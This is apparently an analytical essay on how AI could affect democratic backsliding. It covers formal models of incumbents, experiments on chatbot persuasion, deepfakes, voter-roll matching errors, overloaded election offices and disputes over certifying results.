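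Backsliding then happens in two ways. If the incumbent is very appealing, voters see what he is doing and keep him anyway, because they don't expect to want a replacement. If he is very unappealing, he expects voters to reject him whether or not he manipulates, so manipulation is his only way to stay in office. Voters know this and reject him even when the challenger is worse, which gives him still more reason to manipulate. In their 2019 working version, Luo and Przeworski called the first path "populism" and the second "polarization". Democracy is safe when opposing politicians are neither very appealing nor very unappealing to citizens. Even then, citizens have to allow a more appealing incumbent some security in office.

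Two recent studies bear on how easily an incumbent's advantage builds up. *The Global Incumbency Advantage* (Descamps, Marx and colleagues, 2026) examined all presidential and parliamentary elections since 1945 and found that winning a national election helps the winner keep power later, but that on average the effect is short-lived. That average includes many leaders who never tried to tilt the system in their favor, so it doesn't rule out a lasting advantage for those who did. *Dynamic Democratic Backsliding* (Yeung, 2025) reports a survey in which 4,234 Americans were shown a politician who broke democratic rules one step at a time. A majority were willing to vote him out as the steps went on, even with party and policy interests at stake. Voters may therefore notice gradual backsliding better than the small-steps argument assumes, at least when a survey shows them the steps in order.

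### Which quantities AI could change

The next table links common uses of AI to the quantities in these models. The links are inferred from the models, not measured. Later sections examine the evidence, including evidence that surveillance makes opposition harder or riskier.

| AI use | Quantity | How it could help the incumbent | How it could restrain him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching messages, movements and records | c, the cost of opposing | Police identify organizers early, so opposing becomes riskier | Journalists and lawyers search public records more cheaply |
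| Producing and auditing official documents | q, the restrainer's strength | Agencies bury auditors in generated paperwork | Auditors find irregularities sooner and build stronger cases |
| Drafting laws and legal arguments | ρ, the size of an attempt, and c | Staff turn one large change into many small bills | Small groups can afford to prepare a court challenge |
| Automating government work | z, the incumbent's initial policy range | Software carries out orders that officials would have refused | Software refuses unlawful orders and records who gave them |
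| Managing voter rolls | φ(r), his chance of staying without voters' support | Officials wrongly remove opposition voters in large numbers | Observers spot wrongful removals in time to reverse them |
| Generating political messages | M, how well manipulation sways uninformed voters | The government targets these voters at little cost | Opponents reach the same voters just as cheaply |

These uses affect what the incumbent can get away with, but not what he wants. In its comparison of backsliding countries, the Carnegie Endowment similarly treats digital technology, including surveillance, more as a condition that makes backsliding easier than as one of its main causes.

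The effects on the two sides of each row don't necessarily cancel out. The net effect depends largely on who gets the tool first and who controls the data. An auditor's software raises q only if the government hands over the records. In the deterrence model of Helmke and colleagues, a tool available only to the party in office is more dangerous than one both parties can use equally, because it weakens the threat of retaliation. Even a tool shared equally could end the truce if it let both parties tilt elections much further than before.

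Because of the threshold in the earlier example, a tool's average effect is a poor guide to its danger. Suppose surveillance software adds 1 to the cost of opposition everywhere, and two restrainers both have q at 0.5. The one with c at 3 continues to oppose the attempt, but the one with c at 4.5 gives up, so an attempt that would have passed half the time now always passes. A threat model therefore needs an estimate of how close each restrainer already is to giving up.

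Automated government work fits the framework least well. If officials' willingness to refuse an order is one of the limits on the incumbent, replacing many of them with AI widens z without any attempt ρ for the restrainer to oppose. The closest case in Howell and Wolton is what they call de facto aggrandizement, in which the incumbent expands his power through informal channels partly hidden from the public. He gives up nothing by doing this, but in their model the restrainer can still block it.

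### What the model leaves out

Opposition in the framework is either present or absent, but in practice the kind of opposition also matters. Cleary and Öztürk (2022), in *When Does Backsliding Lead to Breakdown?*, compared five countries and distinguished moderate opponents, who resist particular measures and prepare for the next election, from radical ones, who try to force the leader out early. They conclude that radical tactics made democratic breakdown worse in Turkey, Venezuela and Thailand, while moderation helped democracy survive in Ecuador and, for a time, in Bolivia. The model cannot represent resistance that backfires, because setting b to 1 can only help.

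Cleary and Öztürk also stress that when a president first bypasses the legislature by decree, his opponents can't tell whether he wants one policy or permanent control. Fighting a harmless measure may waste scarce resources or provoke him to go further. The framework, by contrast, assumes the restrainer can see the size of each attempt, although some of the ten models include voters who are unsure of the incumbent's aims.

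The model also has only one restrainer. Real incumbents face several, and their combined strength is hard to calculate if one failure can disable them all. The restrainer's strength and costs stay the same whatever the incumbent does, whereas in practice dismissing an inspector general weakens oversight of his next attempt. In the model, a failed attempt hurts him only if voters hold it against him, which leaves out impeachment and prosecution.

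The model does not cover structural threats. Grillo and colleagues avoid the word "erosion" because it suggests a process that nobody chose, and every model they review starts from people pursuing goals. When honest citizens all use AI to write to an agency, no incumbent is attempting to undermine democracy, so there is no one to oppose.

The models also can't show how large a risk is, because nobody has measured q or c, as the models define them, for a real court or legislature. They leave out a country's wealth, which *Why Democracies Survive* (2022) treats as one of democracy's main protections. That essay reports that from 1920 to 2019, backsliding was followed by democratic survival more often than by breakdown.

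The least-tested part of the theory concerns legislators and judges, who are supposed to limit the executive's powers. Of the 37 empirical papers that Grillo and colleagues classify, 27 are about voters and ten are about elites, and only three of those ten deal with aggrandizement alone. Experiments on voters are easy to run, but few judges or party leaders will take part in one. V-Dem's American scores for 2025 fell most steeply on Congress's ability to check the president, which this part of the theory covers.

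## Persuading and deceiving voters

In Svolik's model, the better an incumbent can sway uninformed voters, the more he gains from manipulation. AI might give both him and his opponents better tools for swaying these voters. Campaigns are meant to change voters' minds, so a chatbot doesn't erode democracy merely by persuading people. It becomes a threat when it deceives them, hides who is behind it, or gives one side a way to reach voters that the others lack.

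Swinging an election this way takes seven steps. Someone produces a message, it reaches voters, they pay attention, some of them change their minds, the change lasts until election day, it affects how they vote, and enough votes change to alter the result. Researchers have studied the fourth step, changing minds, far more closely than the others.

### Making and delivering the message

Campaign ads have become much cheaper to produce. Fred Davis, who makes them, told the *New York Times* that a scene that once cost about $2 million to film now costs about $200,000 to generate, according to IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026). The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-made ads in the 2024 election cycle. Its figure for the 2026 midterms was $187 million, according to Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187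 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026). That money paid for promoting the ads, so it doesn't show how much campaigns saved by using AI to make them.

The true total is probably higher. *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) describes a search for ads that carried an AI disclaimer, had appeared in news stories about AI, or looked artificial. That search would miss the ads most likely to deceive, those whose fabricated footage nobody noticed.

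By 11 October the researchers had found 220 ads, 81% of them from Republican or Republican-aligned sponsors. Only 27% carried an AI disclaimer. One ad, which carried a disclaimer, showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, laughing at cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". Another, with no disclaimer, showed Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia having beauty treatments at a salon.

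Unlike a television ad, a chatbot needs people to reply to it. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tested how hard it is to get those replies by buying ads on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to have a conversation with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the ad, 73 (less than 1%) wrote at least two messages.

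Voters may also go to chatbots on their own. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), from China's state news agency, cites a survey by a foundation of American political consultants. One in five voters planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot, and about two in five had already gotten election details from an AI search summary. Only 1% called AI their most credible source. Campaigns have noticed, and the left-wing group Run for Something now has a service that tracks language models' output about candidates and recommends ways to influence it.

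When voters ask a chatbot about a candidate, nobody has to buy their attention. The companies that build the models also have considerable influence, because they decide which positions a model will argue for. But a chatbot answering such a question usually has no instructions to persuade anyone, while the experiments on persuasion mostly tested chatbots that were told to persuade.

### Changing minds

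*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest of these studies, three experiments with more than 91,000 persuasive conversations with adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for one side, and then rated the statement again. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, the average condition moved opinion by 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points.

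These are points on a scale of agreement. Someone who moves from 30 to 39 still disagrees, so a 9-point effect doesn't mean that 9% of people switched sides.

Information accounted for most of the models' persuasive effect. Models told to use facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring arguments to individuals, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average.

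The researchers made small models more persuasive by training a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would persuade best, and using it to choose each reply. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with a 2024 version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. A company's restrictions on its own chatbot are therefore a weak safeguard, because a campaign with modest resources can train another model.

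A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use information, compared with 78% otherwise. In the most persuasive conditions, almost 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. However, the falsehoods don't seem to have caused the persuasion. One model told to fabricate information made more false claims but was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, a senior author of the study, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The errors look more like a by-product of making many claims, but a campaign that doesn't care about accuracy has no reason to remove them.

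*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots could change opinions about candidates, which might be harder to move than opinions about policies. The experiments took place before the 2024 American election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, and also covered a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics. Over three to five rounds of conversation, chatbots arguing for Donald Trump moved Kamala Harris's supporters toward him, and chatbots arguing for Harris did the reverse. The shifts in preference and voting intention were well above those usually reported for political ads. According to Nature Asia, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, which should have put them on their guard.

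That comparison with ads is indirect, because the figures for ads come from earlier studies of other people. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested chatbots and ads in one experiment. Chatbots raised the share of people in favor of in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20.3 points, and a video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5. The same researchers' 2025 study, which used older models, had found no such gap. The comparison wasn't quite even, since the video lasted a minute at most and the typical conversation ran to seven turns. The 2026 experiment also failed to confirm that using information always makes chatbots more persuasive, because OpenAI's GPT-4.1 became less persuasive when told to rely on it.

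Skilled humans are a harder benchmark than a short video. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against several groups of skilled persuaders and offered cash prizes to the best. The four experiments included 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. The control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

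| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The debaters again, after practice against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead over the coached debaters appears to come from writing more text, faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its lead disappeared, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. An advantage that depends on producing long written replies quickly may not carry over to phone calls or doorstep conversations.

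The AI's persuasion did affect donations in the last experiment, where participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with the control group, while talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

### How long the change lasts

All of these effects fade, and the researchers measured them after different intervals.

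| Experiment | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | Five weeks | About 40–55%, depending on the measure |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | One month | 36–42% |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | More than a month | About a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Five to ten months | About 15% |

The 2026 figure comes from a September survey of people who took part in the earlier experiments. AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared. AI's small remaining lead over human persuaders would matter only in a very close race.

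A conversation in the last week of a campaign therefore still has most of its effect on election day, while one in the spring has lost most of it by November. Regular conversations might sustain the effect, but these follow-ups measured only what remained after one or a few.

### From conversations to votes

Suppose a campaign is trying to win over a million voters. It reaches 10% of them, a fifth of those engage with a chatbot, and 3% of the people who engage switch sides:

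1,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.03 = 600 voters

A voter who switches candidates takes a vote from one and gives it to the other, so 600 switches change the margin by 1,200 votes. If half the effect fades before election day, the margin changes by 600. Persuading an opponent's supporter to stay home, as Kramer tried to do in New Hampshire, changes the margin by only one vote.

The 3% is an assumption, because the experimental results can't be converted directly into votes. The example still shows which steps matter most.

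| What changes | Voters who switch | Change in the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 600 | 1,200 |
| Half the effect fades | 300 | 600 |
| Only 15% of the effect survives, as after five to ten months | 90 | 180 |
| People engage at the rate of the $1 offer on Meta, about 0.9% | 27 | About 50 |

If all one million people vote, 1,200 votes is 0.12% of the total. Those votes change the result only if the race is closer than that and the other side isn't doing the same thing equally well.

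Getting people to engage with a chatbot matters more here than how persuasive it is. AI was about one and a half times as persuasive as elite debaters, but replacing the Meta engagement rate with the one in the example multiplies the result by more than twenty. A threat model for chatbot persuasion should therefore focus mainly on how the chatbot gets an audience. Unlike a campaign's own chatbot, a popular assistant already has one.

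Cost estimates are just as sensitive to assumptions. In a 2025 study, Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with chatbots and $100 with YouTube ads that viewers can't skip. They assumed that chatbots keep their full survey effect in real life, while ads keep only 1% of theirs. The researchers meant the 1%, the lowest guess among 12 experts they had asked, as a cautious assumption about ads. The median guess of 14% would lower the cost of ads to about $7 per voter, making them far cheaper than chatbots even if chatbots keep their full effect.

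### The verification gap

With deception, someone also has to find out that the message is false. The 2026 experiments illustrate the verification gap between producing content and checking it. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, so it made a claim about every 23 seconds, faster than anyone could look them up.

The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to how strongly participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). False claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

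Automated fact-checking can narrow the gap. To measure accuracy, both of Hackenburg's teams used a system that checked claims by searching the web, and in the 2025 study its ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers (correlation 0.84). If such tools ran alongside a conversation, persuasive AI could leave voters better informed than ordinary campaigning does, since much of that is selective or misleading too. But a campaign that benefits from the errors has little reason to provide such a tool.

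The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, reports that the chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognize AI-made images, audio or video, even those they had made themselves. Professional editors also have trouble recognizing AI-made material. OpenAI reported in October that Iranian operatives had placed almost 100 fabricated stories, written with ChatGPT under invented reporters' names, in real news outlets.

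Platforms that remove false posts face the same imbalance, because moderators have to catch every version of a post and the sender needs them to miss only one. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook data engineer, told Xinhua that people spreading disinformation can keep changing a post slightly until a version gets through.

Disclaimers make a video easier to check by telling viewers how it was made. About 30 US states have laws on deepfakes in campaign ads, but not all of those laws require a disclaimer, and no general federal law does. A disclaimer also doesn't show whether the ad's claims are true, and it doesn't seem to weaken persuasion. In the 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot that introduced itself as an AI was as persuasive as one that claimed to be human. Labels can stop people from mistaking a fabricated scene for a real one, but they probably won't do more than that.

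### The liar's dividend

Fakes also help people who want to dismiss real evidence. A politician caught on tape can call the tape a fake, and that claim becomes more believable as fakes become more common. Researchers call this benefit the liar's dividend.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether politicians keep more support after a scandal if they falsely deny it. In five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, they compared support for a politician after different responses to a scandal. They expected a false denial to help in two ways. It might make people unsure enough to give the politician the benefit of the doubt, or it might rally his core supporters by presenting the story as an attack by the other side.

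Williamson explains in *Brief 85*, a summary of the research, that politicians who falsely called reports of their wrongdoing "fake news" kept more support than those who apologized or stayed silent. The tactic worked on voters from different parties, but it worked less well when there was video of the wrongdoing. In another experiment, fact-checking removed the benefit.

The result for video may not last, because it dates from before the 2026 campaign, when fabricated video of candidates became a regular part of American political advertising. A university survey cited in KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) found that about 61% of Americans were concerned that misleading AI-made audio or video had affected the midterms. People who worry about fakes may be more willing to believe a politician who claims to be the victim of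 one. Researchers could test this by repeating the video experiment.

The liar's dividend is an unusual threat because a politician can dismiss real evidence as fake without using AI himself. He only needs voters to know that convincing fakes exist. This also matters for backsliding, because if a recording showed an incumbent pressing an election official to change a count, voters could punish him only if they believed it was real.

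General warnings to distrust what they see protect voters from fakes, but may also make it easier for politicians to deny real recordings. Fact-checking a specific recording avoids this problem because it can confirm that the recording is real. The fact-check has to come quickly and from someone the politician's supporters will believe.

### What happened in recent elections

The 2024 presidential election was supposed to be the first "AI election", with experts warning of a flood of deepfakes and fabricated evidence of fraud, according to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026). That prediction failed. Judging by the Wesleyan researchers' figure of $50,000, AI hardly featured in paid advertising that year. In May 2025, Chen and colleagues concluded that chatbots posed no substantially greater threat through mass persuasion than existing methods, but warned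 that this might change. Their conclusion was fair for the models of the time, but it no longer describes the technology or how much campaigns use it.

The 2026 midterms were a larger test, and the strategists NPR interviewed saw little effect from the ads. Basil Smikle, a Democrat, thought many were too absurd to work, and Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican, could not recall a memorable one. More than 90% of the spending supported Republican candidates, many of whom lost.

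This is weak evidence in either direction. Nobody in the report measured the ads' effect on votes, and Chen and colleagues cite research showing that political professionals are poor at predicting which messages persuade. Wins and losses don't help much either, because they could have happened without AI. Ken Paxton, the attorney general of Texas, beat Senator John Cornyn in the Republican primary after an ad for Paxton used AI to show Cornyn dancing with a Democratic congresswoman. Paxton then lost to his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, after Paxton's side made several deepfake ads about Talarico.

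Most of the midterm money that researchers counted paid for one-way ads, whereas the large effects in the experiments came from conversations. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word written message. Even if the ads had failed completely, we wouldn't learn much about chatbots from that. Some campaigns now reportedly use AI for two-way text conversations with voters, which would be a much better test.

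The Canadian and Polish elections of 2025 give a little evidence from outside the United States. Lin and colleagues found that chatbots could also shift the preferences of voters who talked to them before those elections. But the researchers set up the conversations themselves, so their results don't show what effect AI had on either election.

### Why experiments and elections can disagree

The most obvious reason is attention. Survey companies pay people to take part, but a campaign can't make a voter spend 14 minutes discussing housing policy. Chen and colleagues compared transcripts and found that paid survey participants engaged more readily, or were easier to persuade, than people recruited through the Meta ads.

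Experiments also usually present only one side. Voters in a real campaign hear from the opponent too, and from friends and family, who may be more persuasive than a stranger. Most of the experiments asked about policies, on which many people have no firm opinion, whereas most voters in a general election know which party they prefer. AI's lead over humans was also larger among participants who knew less about the issue. A 2018 review of 49 field experiments found that campaign contact had minimal persuasive effects in general elections. Some skepticism that opinion changes measured in surveys would carry over to votes is therefore justified.

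The experiments could also understate the danger. They mostly tested brief contact with an unfamiliar chatbot, while many people now use the same assistant every week and may come to trust it. Campaigns get better with practice, and the models in the 2026 experiments are already less capable than the latest ones.

A campaign could settle part of this argument by choosing at random which voters are offered conversations with an AI chatbot, then surveying everyone afterwards. American voter records would show who turned out. Because the ballot is secret, researchers would still have to rely on people's own reports of how they voted, but those people would have been free to ignore the chatbot.

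## Running elections and accepting their results

Before anyone votes, officials have to decide who may vote and who may run. Afterwards they have to count the ballots and declare a result, and the loser has to accept it. AI is most useful where this work consists of comparing records or writing documents, so voter registration and legal disputes are more exposed to it than a count of paper ballots.

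Bermeo found that leaders who want to tilt an election now tend to start long before polling day. In *Compared Autocratization*, Batista studied 35 countries where democracy gave way to electoral autocracy, a system that holds elections the opposition has little chance of winning. He argues that fraud on polling day is riskier than acting early because it requires a network of people around the country who are willing to commit crimes, and getting caught exposes the whole effort.

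| Stage | What AI could do | Who could use it | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Compare whole voter lists with other databases; write thousands of challenges | Incumbent, party, activists | Notice to the voter, time to reply, limits on late removals |
| Candidacy | Search nomination papers for faults and draft objections | Incumbent, rival party | A chance to correct errors; courts |
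| Voting | Send voters false instructions | Foreign state, party, activists | Quick official corrections; provisional ballots |
| Counting | Help intruders get into election offices' networks | Foreign state, criminals | Paper ballots, offline machines, audits |
| Certification | Fabricate evidence that gives officials a pretext to refuse | Incumbent, losing party | A legal duty to certify, deadlines, court orders |
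| Disputes | Draft many complaints and lawsuits at once | Losing party, activists | Rules of evidence; penalties for baseless claims |

These are possibilities, and the evidence is much better for some than for others. It is best for registration.

### Matching and challenging voter rolls

Voter rolls go out of date as people move or die, so officials have good reason to check them against other records. In an automated check, a state uploads its roll, and software looks for each person in another database and flags anyone who seems ineligible. A local office then writes to each flagged voter and cancels the registration if the voter doesn't send proof of eligibility by the deadline. A wrong flag does little harm if the office or the voter corrects it in time.

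The largest recent example is Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE), which the US government created 40 years ago to check whether immigrants qualified for public benefits. Texas Public Radio's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) linked SAVE to Social Security records in 2025 and encouraged states to upload their entire voter rolls. SAVE matches records rather than using a language model, but its results show what happens when a government automates voter roll checks.

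A federal program for checking voter eligibility had processed at least 67 million registrations by May 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration promotes program to check voter eligibility* (2026). DHS said the first 60 million checks identified about 24,000 potential noncitizens, or 0.04%.

Many of those flags were wrong. ProPublica's *Not ready for prime time* (2026), an investigation with The Texas Tribune, reports that SAVE flagged 74 voters in Boone County, Missouri, and that more than half were citizens. One of them had registered at his own naturalization ceremony, with help from the county clerk's staff. SAVE doesn't always record that someone born abroad has since become a citizen. Before anyone had confirmed the results, Missouri told counties to temporarily block flagged voters from voting. Popular Information's *The broken database that could upend the 2026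 election* (2026) reports that a later comparison with passport data cut St. Louis County's list from 691 names to 133. At least 558 of the original flags there, or about 81%, were therefore wrong.

An invented example shows how such errors add up. Suppose a matching system wrongly flags 0.5% of a state's 5 million eligible voters, and a fifth of those people miss the deadline to reply:

5,000,000 × 0.005 × 0.2 = 5,000 people who lose their vote

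The system correctly classifies 99.5% of eligible voters, but nearly everyone it flags is eligible. If the roll also contained 1,000 noncitizens and the system flagged them all, 25,000 of the 26,000 people flagged (96%) would still be eligible. False flags outnumber correct ones whenever the people the system is meant to find are rare enough.

SAVE has flagged far fewer people than this, but the share who don't reply may be much higher than a fifth. Human Rights Watch's *US: New Hurdles to Having Votes Counted* (2026) reports that Utah wrote to more than 5,000 voters whose citizenship it could not verify, and fewer than 2,000 replied.

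| | Invented example | Closer to SAVE and Utah |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged, out of 5 million | At least 25,000 | 2,000 |
| Eligible voters among them | 25,000 | 1,000, if half the flags are wrong |
| Share who don't reply | 20% | 60% |
| Eligible voters who lose their vote | 5,000 | 600 |

The second column is still rough. Some of the people who ignored Utah's letters may have moved away or may not be citizens. Utah also sent the people who ignored its letters ballots limited to federal offices, so they did not lose their vote completely.

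The margin between the parties changes by less than the number of lost votes. If all 5,000 people in the example would have voted, 60% for one party and 40% for the other, the second party gains 1,000 votes on the first. If they would have split evenly, the margin stays the same. An incumbent therefore benefits only if the errors fall mostly on his opponents' supporters. In the formal model, such errors raise φ, his chance of staying in office after voters have rejected him.

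Private citizens can also try to get voters removed from the rolls. Georgia's 2021 election law put no limit on how many registrations one voter may challenge within a county. AI could match voter rolls against other records and write a separate challenge for each name it flags, leaving the county to check them all. Civil rights groups could use the same software to find wrongful removals, if they can get the records.

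### What limited the checks in 2026

A federal judge blocked the expanded SAVE in June 2026, but in late September the Supreme Court revived it while the case continues, with three dissents (*No. 26A308*). Federal law bans states from systematically removing voters within 90 days of a federal election, but the majority said officials could still use SAVE for inquiries about individuals.

A separate executive order directs DHS to send each state a list of its adult citizens. The Supreme Court noted in its opinion on that order that states don't have to use the lists. But the order also directs the attorney general to prioritize investigating officials who issue federal ballots to ineligible voters. An election official who ignores a list may therefore fear prosecution, which raises the cost of opposition (c in the formal model).

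Five weeks before the 2026 midterms, the search for noncitizens on the voter rolls had not produced purges large enough to affect the elections meaningfully, according to News From The States' *Trump thwarted in hunt for rare noncitizen voters as midterms near* (2026). Homeland Security News Wire's *Supreme Court Reauthorizes SAVE Program, but It's Not as Big a Deal* calls SAVE just one more tool, which state and federal law limit to narrow uses, and suggests it may even slightly improve the rolls. That judgment is fair for autumn 2026, but the federal ban on systematic purges within 90 days of an election does not protect a voter whose state runs the check a year before.

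Smaller harms did occur. Human Rights Watch reports that Alaska marked more than 3,000 voters inactive while asking them to confirm their citizenship. North Carolina wrote to nearly 1,400 voters two days before early voting began. Citizens who got the letter could still vote, but some may have thought they couldn't. Kramer's robocalls in New Hampshire relied on the same kind of misunderstanding, although nobody has shown that the officials who sent the letter intended to cause it.

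### Overloading election offices

Election offices must by law answer requests for public records, so staff have to find the documents, remove private information and send them out. After the 2020 election, coordinated activists sent so many requests that Maricopa County, Arizona, and other jurisdictions had to divert substantial staff time from running elections to retrieving documents. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues use the case to show that people could overload an office before generative AI existed. Without it, the activists needed many people willing to write requests.

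AI removes most of the effort of writing requests to an election office. Suppose, for illustration, that a person with a language model needs 30 seconds to produce a request and the office needs four hours to answer it. In 100 minutes, that person can produce 200 different requests, which would take one employee 800 hours to answer, or 20 weeks of full-time work. If the requests arrive in September, staff have to answer them while also testing equipment and mailing ballots. Every request can be lawful and polite, so a chatbot trained to refuse harmful instructions has no obvious reason to refuse to write them.

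To manage floods of records requests, election offices can combine similar ones, publish popular records in advance, or use AI to search their files. They could also charge higher fees or reject requests that look machine-written, but those measures would shut out ordinary citizens too. Public records requests also help people hold election officials to account. ProPublica's reporters used them to get some of the emails that revealed SAVE's errors, and tighter limits on access would have made those errors harder to find.

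It is unclear how often people now use AI to burden election offices with requests. The Maricopa case shows that having to respond to requests can disrupt election work, but not whether anyone has used AI to generate them. Offices could investigate by recording how many requests they receive, how long each takes and how many come from the same sender.

### Breaking into election offices

An intruder usually starts by sending an election official a convincing message to get a password, then uses it to reach email accounts or the voter registration database. He then has to change, steal or lock something important without the office noticing and restoring it from a backup. AI helps most clearly with the first step because it can write the message or clone a trusted voice.

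Attackers already use that step against governments. Reuters' *Malicious actors using AI to pose as senior US officials, FBI says* (2025) reports that impostors used text messages and AI-generated voice messages to try to get into the personal accounts of state and federal officials. EconoTimes' *FBI, CISA Warn of AI Cyber Threats Ahead of US Midterms* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that helps states protect elections, jointly warned about AI-powered attacks on election officials and voters.

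There is much less evidence of damage to voting itself. According to CISA (2022), the same two agencies had no reports that cyber activity had ever prevented a registered voter from voting or compromised the integrity of any ballot. Attackers' tools have improved a great deal since then, but the security company Check Point reached a similar view in June 2026. It expected more attacks on campaigns, fundraising platforms and government services, but current intelligence did not indicate widespread attacks on voting or counting systems, according to MeriTalk's *Hackers targeting 2026 midterm elections, report says* (2026).

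Federal help for states weakened over the same period. CISA had run a war room for every federal election cycle since 2018, where it shared intelligence with state and local officials and updated reporters every few hours. Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026) quotes the *New York Times* as reporting that the agency would be largely absent on Election Day in 2026. ABC News' *40 days to midterms* (2026) reports that CISA released its plan for protecting election systems 40 days before the vote, which election officials called too late. Excélsior's *Agencia de seguridad electoral de EU no ofrecerá ruedas de prensa hoy* (2026) describes cuts to the staff and funding of CISA's election programs. It also reports that a spokesperson told NBC News the agency had the specialists and tools it needed and was stronger than ever.

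AI companies do a little of the monitoring. OpenAI and Anthropic opened operations centers to watch for election-related misuse of their own models, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Have Strengthened Election Security Against AI-Driven Disinformation* (2026). The companies can't see what people do with models that run on private computers, and they have no authority over a county's network.

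Most of the AI-related incidents on record from the midterms involved deception. *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (Swenson, 2026) describes videos about two Democratic Senate candidates, probably from a Russian network. *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data* (Markovic, 2026) reports an FBI warning that scammers were cloning candidates' voices and setting up phony voter registration pages. The scammers wanted money and personal data, but a victim of a fake registration page might also believe she had registered and learn at the polls that she hadn't.

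An election security center reported limited threats on Election Day (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Election security center reports limited threats as voting glitches fuel fraud claims*). The report is better evidence that voting went ahead normally than that there were no intrusions, because quiet data theft might not be discovered for months.

### Certification and disputed results

Certification is the step in which local and then state officials formally declare the totals. In most states, officials are legally required to certify, and those who suspect fraud are supposed to leave the question to recounts and courts. An official who refuses can still delay the process and give the losing side something to rally around.

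AI can supply reasons to refuse to accept election results. A language model can turn ordinary variation between precincts into a professional-looking report of "anomalies", or draft sworn statements for people to sign. Such claims take longer to check than to produce, which matters more in elections because certification deadlines leave little time for checking. Courts are a fairly good safeguard because they can demand witnesses and penalize lawyers for baseless claims, but they help less with online rumors because people can spread those without having to testify.

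A real fault can also start a dispute, without AI or any fabrication. In Westchester County, New York, a problem with ballot scanners lasted much of Election Day in 2026, and some right-wing commentators called it a sign of fraud. NPR's *Tens of millions cast ballots for midterms despite worries of Trump's interference* (2026) reports that both candidates in the competitive House race there told voters not to be deterred. Mike Lawler, the Republican incumbent, wrote, "Every ballot will be counted." His supporters were probably more likely to believe him than an election office or a fact-checker. A candidate who wanted to contest the result could have used the same fault as evidence.

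UA.News' *Polling Places Are Preparing for the Government to Disrupt the Elections* (2026), a summary of CNN's reporting, describes election officials' plans for federal agents seizing ballots, along with lawsuits over disputed ballots in California and certification procedures in Alaska. Federal officials had also written to local offices asking them to set aside certain ballots until they verified the voters' identities, and the offices refused. All of this depended on whether particular officials would say no, not on AI. The formal model represents that decision as the restrainer's choice.

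### Why the count is hard to steal

Westchester also shows the value of paper ballots. When the scanners failed, voters left their ballots with election workers to scan later. The fault caused delay and suspicion, but the paper record of each vote survived.

Paper also lets officials check the machines. In a risk-limiting audit, they draw ballots at random and read them by hand until the sample gives strong evidence that the reported winner won. If it never does, they count every ballot by hand. With a 5% risk limit, a wrong result has at most a 5% chance of going uncorrected. In a two-candidate race, an audit that reads ballots one at a time needs about 600 ballots on average if the winner leads by ten percentage points, and about 60,000 if the lead is one point.

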